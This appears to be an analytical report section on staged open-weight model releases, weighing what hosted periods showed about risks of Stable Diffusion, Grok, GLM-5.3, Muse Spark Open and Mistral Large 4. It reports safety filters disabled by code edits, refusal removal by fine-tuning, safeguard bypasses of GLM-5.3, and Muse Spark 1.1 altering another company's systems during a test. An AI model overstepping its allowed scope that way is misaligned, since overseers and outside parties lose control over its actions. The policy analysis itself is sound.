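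Stability AI, a British company, let people use Stable Diffusion, its model for turning written descriptions into pictures, before releasing the weights. On 10 August 2022, when the company began giving the weights to researchers, it reported that more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day. Twelve days later it published the weights for everyone. By then, copies had leaked to the message board 4chan, where people were using them to make nude pictures of celebrities.

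The testers made 1.7 million images a day, which was a serious test of the model's ordinary abilities, but they couldn't train it on their own pictures. The published software included a classifier that blocked sexual images, but users could disable it by changing a few lines of code.

The most important technique for modifying Stable Diffusion wasn't public when the model was released. Three days later, on 25 August, researchers at Google described DreamBooth, which teaches an image model to depict a particular person or object from about three to five photographs. They had developed it on a different model, but hobbyists had it working on Stable Diffusion within weeks. A longer beta test of the hosted service wouldn't have shown what DreamBooth could do, because the testers couldn't apply it.

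People used open image models, and copies fine-tuned from them, to make sexual images of children. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that looked most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them to break British law. Offenders favoured open models such as Stable Diffusion because they could run and adapt them offline, and some had trained copies on pictures of real victims. In 2024 the IWF found more than 3,500 new criminal images on the same forum.

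These counts leave out anything people made but never posted. Still, this is the clearest recorded case of serious harm among models opened after a hosted period, and the harm came mostly from people modifying the weights and running them in private.

Stability AI could have checked for signs of this danger without any customers. It couldn't have measured the danger directly, because most countries forbid making such images even as a test, but it could have measured two abilities that combine to produce it: whether a copy without the classifier makes nude images, and how easily a fine-tuned copy learns a real person's face. It could also have examined its training data more closely. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the web collection that supplied the training images, had links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse.

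### Grok, where the published model was a different one

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began offering its Grok chatbot to some users of the social network X in November 2023, and published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024. This is the example that Barrett and colleagues gave of a staged release.

But the weights xAI published were a checkpoint (a saved copy) from the end of pretraining in October 2023, before xAI had trained the model for conversation. People on X had spent four months talking to a later version that had received that training. A model fresh from pretraining mostly continues the text it receives and hasn't been trained to refuse anything. The four months of use were therefore decent evidence about what Grok-1 knew, but almost none about how the downloaded model would respond to a dangerous request.

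xAI waited longer with Grok 2, which it launched in August 2024 and opened a year later. The match between the hosted and published weights is hard to check here too, because xAI had updated the hosted model in the meantime and Musk referred to the published one as Grok 2.5. Musk had explained in early 2025 that xAI's general approach was to open each version once the next was fully out. So the timing depended on when the company had something better to sell. By August 2025 xAI had replaced Grok 2 twice, and several open models from other developers were stronger. That is a good reason to expect little harm from the release, but it would have been just as good if nobody had ever used Grok 2 on X.

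### GLM-5.3 and two weeks of evaluation

Z.ai came closer to the recommended procedure when it launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Concordia AI researcher Gabriel Wagner, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights.

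Z.ai announced the delay because its own tests showed that the model had become much better at attacking software. Customers' behaviour can't have prompted the delay, because they got access the same day it was announced. Z.ai had rewarded the model during training for finding security flaws, but according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* it hadn't intended such a large improvement in exploiting them.

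During the two weeks, Z.ai carried out its safety evaluation with vetted security partners in controlled environments, not mainly by watching the public use the model. Subscribers could use it from $18 a month, but eWeek reports that Z.ai kept the sensitive exploit features for the partners and added safeguards against malicious requests. If no subscriber built a dangerous exploit in that time, the restrictions would explain that just as well as a weakness in the model would.

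Z.ai also spent the hosted fortnight on what it called hardening, which could have meant better filters or more safety training. Neither would have made the fortnight more informative about the release, because filters don't apply to downloaded copies and retraining changes the weights. The benchmark scores on the *GLM-5.3* model card match those Z.ai announced on 14 August, so the company may not have retrained the model, or may have retrained it without repeating the tests.

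The model card describes the benchmark settings at length but gives no results from the partners' evaluation. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the partners found anything, whether Z.ai fixed it, or what result would have stopped the release. Z.ai announced the length of the delay before the evaluation was finished and kept to it. The evaluation may still have been thorough, but outsiders can't distinguish a thorough evaluation that found nothing from a superficial one.

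Two weeks is also a short time to assess a model. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. If the agency had started on GLM-5.3 at launch and taken as long, it would have finished about a week after the weights were released. The GLM-5.2 assessment found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. However, CAISI thought the model might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models the agency had tested.

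Outside tests of the hosted model confirmed that it was a strong programmer, which is the kind of thing hosted access shows well. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored GLM-5.3 at 60 on its index of general ability, level with Kimi K3, then the best open model. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the model came second on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects.

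Before the release, people argued about it from benchmarks rather than from what GLM-5.3's customers were doing with it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably speed up cyberattacks considerably. OpenAI sells closed models, so it has an interest in people believing this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested the alarm might be exaggerated, because Kimi K3 had failed to run arbitrary code, the most severe kind of attack, on any of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench. The strongest closed models managed it on 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. That comparison is reassuring about K3, but GLM-5.3 had scored much higher than K3 on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests.

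IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the weights came with a new licence condition, which requires companies that sell access to the model to pass a security review by Z.ai if their revenue is above a certain level. The review may recover a little of the oversight that Z.ai gave up, but only over large hosts. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't control how people modified or used the published model.

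The most worrying findings about GLM-5.3 have come from experiments. Anthropic's researchers got past its safeguards in most of their simulated tests, and Ament and colleagues used it to turn Mozilla's security fixes into working attacks on Firefox. Z.ai or its partners could have run both experiments before the release, without waiting for a customer to try the same thing, and may have done so.

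Open models can also be useful in ways that a hosted trial might miss. When Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by OpenAI's agents, guardrails stopped the leading American models from helping, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead. CAISI had counted it against GLM-5.2 that the model would work on exploits, but this was presumably part of why it was useful to Hugging Face.

Z.ai did release the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, while still holding back those of the larger model. The smaller model had first been available anonymously, as Ox Alpha, on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Users there liked it before Z.ai revealed what it was. An anonymous trial is a good way to find out whether people like a model when the developer's name can't influence them, but these users were still only sending it prompts.

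### Muse Spark and the safeguards that stayed behind

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, but it launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as a closed model. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* suggested that Meta did this because its enormous spending on AI had to start paying for itself. Meta said at the time that it planned to open later versions. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that anyone can download.

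Those six months of hosting covered more than one model. The open release derives from Muse Spark 1.2, with additional safety training for use outside Meta's services, according to Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), which relays a report by SiliconANGLE. Version 1.1 reached the public API only on 9 July, so version 1.2 can have had at most 14 weeks of use. Because of the additional training, the weights that people downloaded in October also differed from version 1.2.

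In the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, its first safety evaluation of the model, Meta judged that Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk was probably high before safeguards but acceptable with them inside the Meta AI app. If that was right, months without a biological incident in the app would be unsurprising and would mainly reflect the safeguards, not the model's risk without them.

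Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, loss of control and the model's resistance to adversarial prompts. Meta was about to sell access to the model, so it was natural to test it as customers would use it.

Meta's public assurances about the open version are weaker. Mint (2026) reports that the company added safety training because people can modify open weights and run them independently, and that the model passed release criteria based on Meta's scaling framework, its policy for managing severe risks. ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) adds that Meta claimed to have built in "strong safeguards". Neither account mentions Meta fine-tuning the model to be harmful and testing the result, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. The extra safety training is sensible, but the experiments on tamper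 resistance give little reason to expect it to survive a determined attack.

The most serious incident that Meta disclosed during the hosted months occurred in a cybersecurity test, not in customer use, when version 1.1 altered another company's systems. MacCarthy points out that Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it had opened the API to the public. Anybody who checked the public record in late July would have seen a quiet period. The incident shows that outsiders can't reliably tell when a quiet period began or ended until the developer has reported what it knows. It doesn't show that the open weights are dangerous, because the test environment failed as well as the model.

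From the first day, Meta worked with Apple to let people run Muse Spark Open on two Mac Studio desktops with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each, where Meta could not monitor its use. CNA notes that running open models at scale can still take a lot of computing power and expertise. But a small group with two expensive desktops can now run an 816-billion-parameter model without renting a server, so size alone is less likely to confine such models to data centres where someone keeps records.

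Meta has some good arguments for the release that have nothing to do with hosting. According to Arab 48, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on one coding test, against 85 for Kimi K3, though it did better at choosing and using software tools. So people could probably already download something as good for programming. Meta also kept its stronger Muse Wonder models closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, partly for security reasons.

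In August, Meta had also released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model derived from Muse Spark, with open weights. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2. Meta could have learned more about refusal removal from two months of watching what people did to Glimmer than from hosting Spark over the same period. But Glimmer is less than a twenty-fifth the size of Muse Spark Open, so it would have been a poor guide to how capable the larger model becomes after modification.

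### What a handful of cases can settle

In the newest case, which isn't complete, Mistral opened an API preview of its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026 and planned to release the weights afterwards. TechCentral.ie describes the model as a trillion-parameter challenger to the Chinese open models.

That leaves five completed releases in which a hosted model came first: Stable Diffusion, two versions of Grok, GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open. Nobody has publicly linked any of them to a catastrophe. If each release independently had the same chance *p* of leading to one, the probability of seeing none in five would be (1 − *p*)^5, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 45%. So by the usual statistical standard, these five releases can't rule out a chance of catastrophe as high as about 45% per release. Ruling out a 1% chance would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe. Hardly anyone thinks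 the true figure is near 45%, but their confidence comes from tests of the models and general knowledge of the world, not from these five cases.

How long people have had to look for harm also matters. The IWF published its study 14 months after Stable Diffusion's release. Someone reviewing the release after two weeks, the length of GLM-5.3's whole evaluation, would have found leaked copies and celebrity nudes but no study of the far worse images. The accounts of Muse Spark Open date from the days around its release, so we can't yet conclude anything from the fact that they don't mention harm.

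Nobody has assembled a comparison group either, and finding out what a hosted period contributes would take a set of similar models whose weights developers published on the first day. It's also easy to blame a release for harm that would have happened anyway. Axios reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government in the week that Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. The model's weights weren't public yet, so the attack can't have used them. If it had come a month later, many people would have suspected that GLM-5.3 was used.

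The record is also biased against hosting in one respect, because it includes only models whose weights were published. Hosting should help most when a developer sees trouble and decides to keep the weights private. OpenAI, for example, caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 over two years and never published the model's weights. It also had commercial reasons to keep them private, so this isn't clear evidence that hosting prevented a harmful release. A fair judgement of hosted periods would have to include models that developers decided not to open, but companies rarely explain those decisions.

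### The cases side by side

In the table, "tests on modified weights" means tests that the developer or its partners reported before publishing the model.

| Model | What came before the weights | Were the published weights the ones people had used? | Tests on modified weights | What became known afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Nine months of releasing smaller versions as weights | No, people had used weaker models from the same family | Yes, partners fine-tuned GPT-2 for propaganda | A student had already flooded a public consultation with generated comments |
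| Stable Diffusion (2022) | A short beta test, with 1.7 million images a day | Probably close, since the beta ran until shortly before release | None reported | Abusive images of children, many from adapted copies |
| Grok-1 (2024) | Four months as a chatbot on X | No, xAI published an earlier checkpoint without conversational training | None reported | No serious harm publicly linked to it |
| Grok 2 (2025) | A year of hosting, until newer models had replaced it | Unclear, since xAI had updated the hosted model | None reported | No serious harm publicly linked to it |
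| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Two weeks of hosting, with separate access for security partners | Unclear, since Z.ai also did "hardening" in that time | Partners evaluated the model, but their results aren't on the model card | Working attacks on Firefox in experiments |
| Muse Spark Open (2026) | Six months of hosting earlier versions | No, Meta added safety training | Not mentioned in accounts of the launch | Too early to judge |
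| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | An API preview from 6 October | Not yet known | Not yet known | Not yet known |
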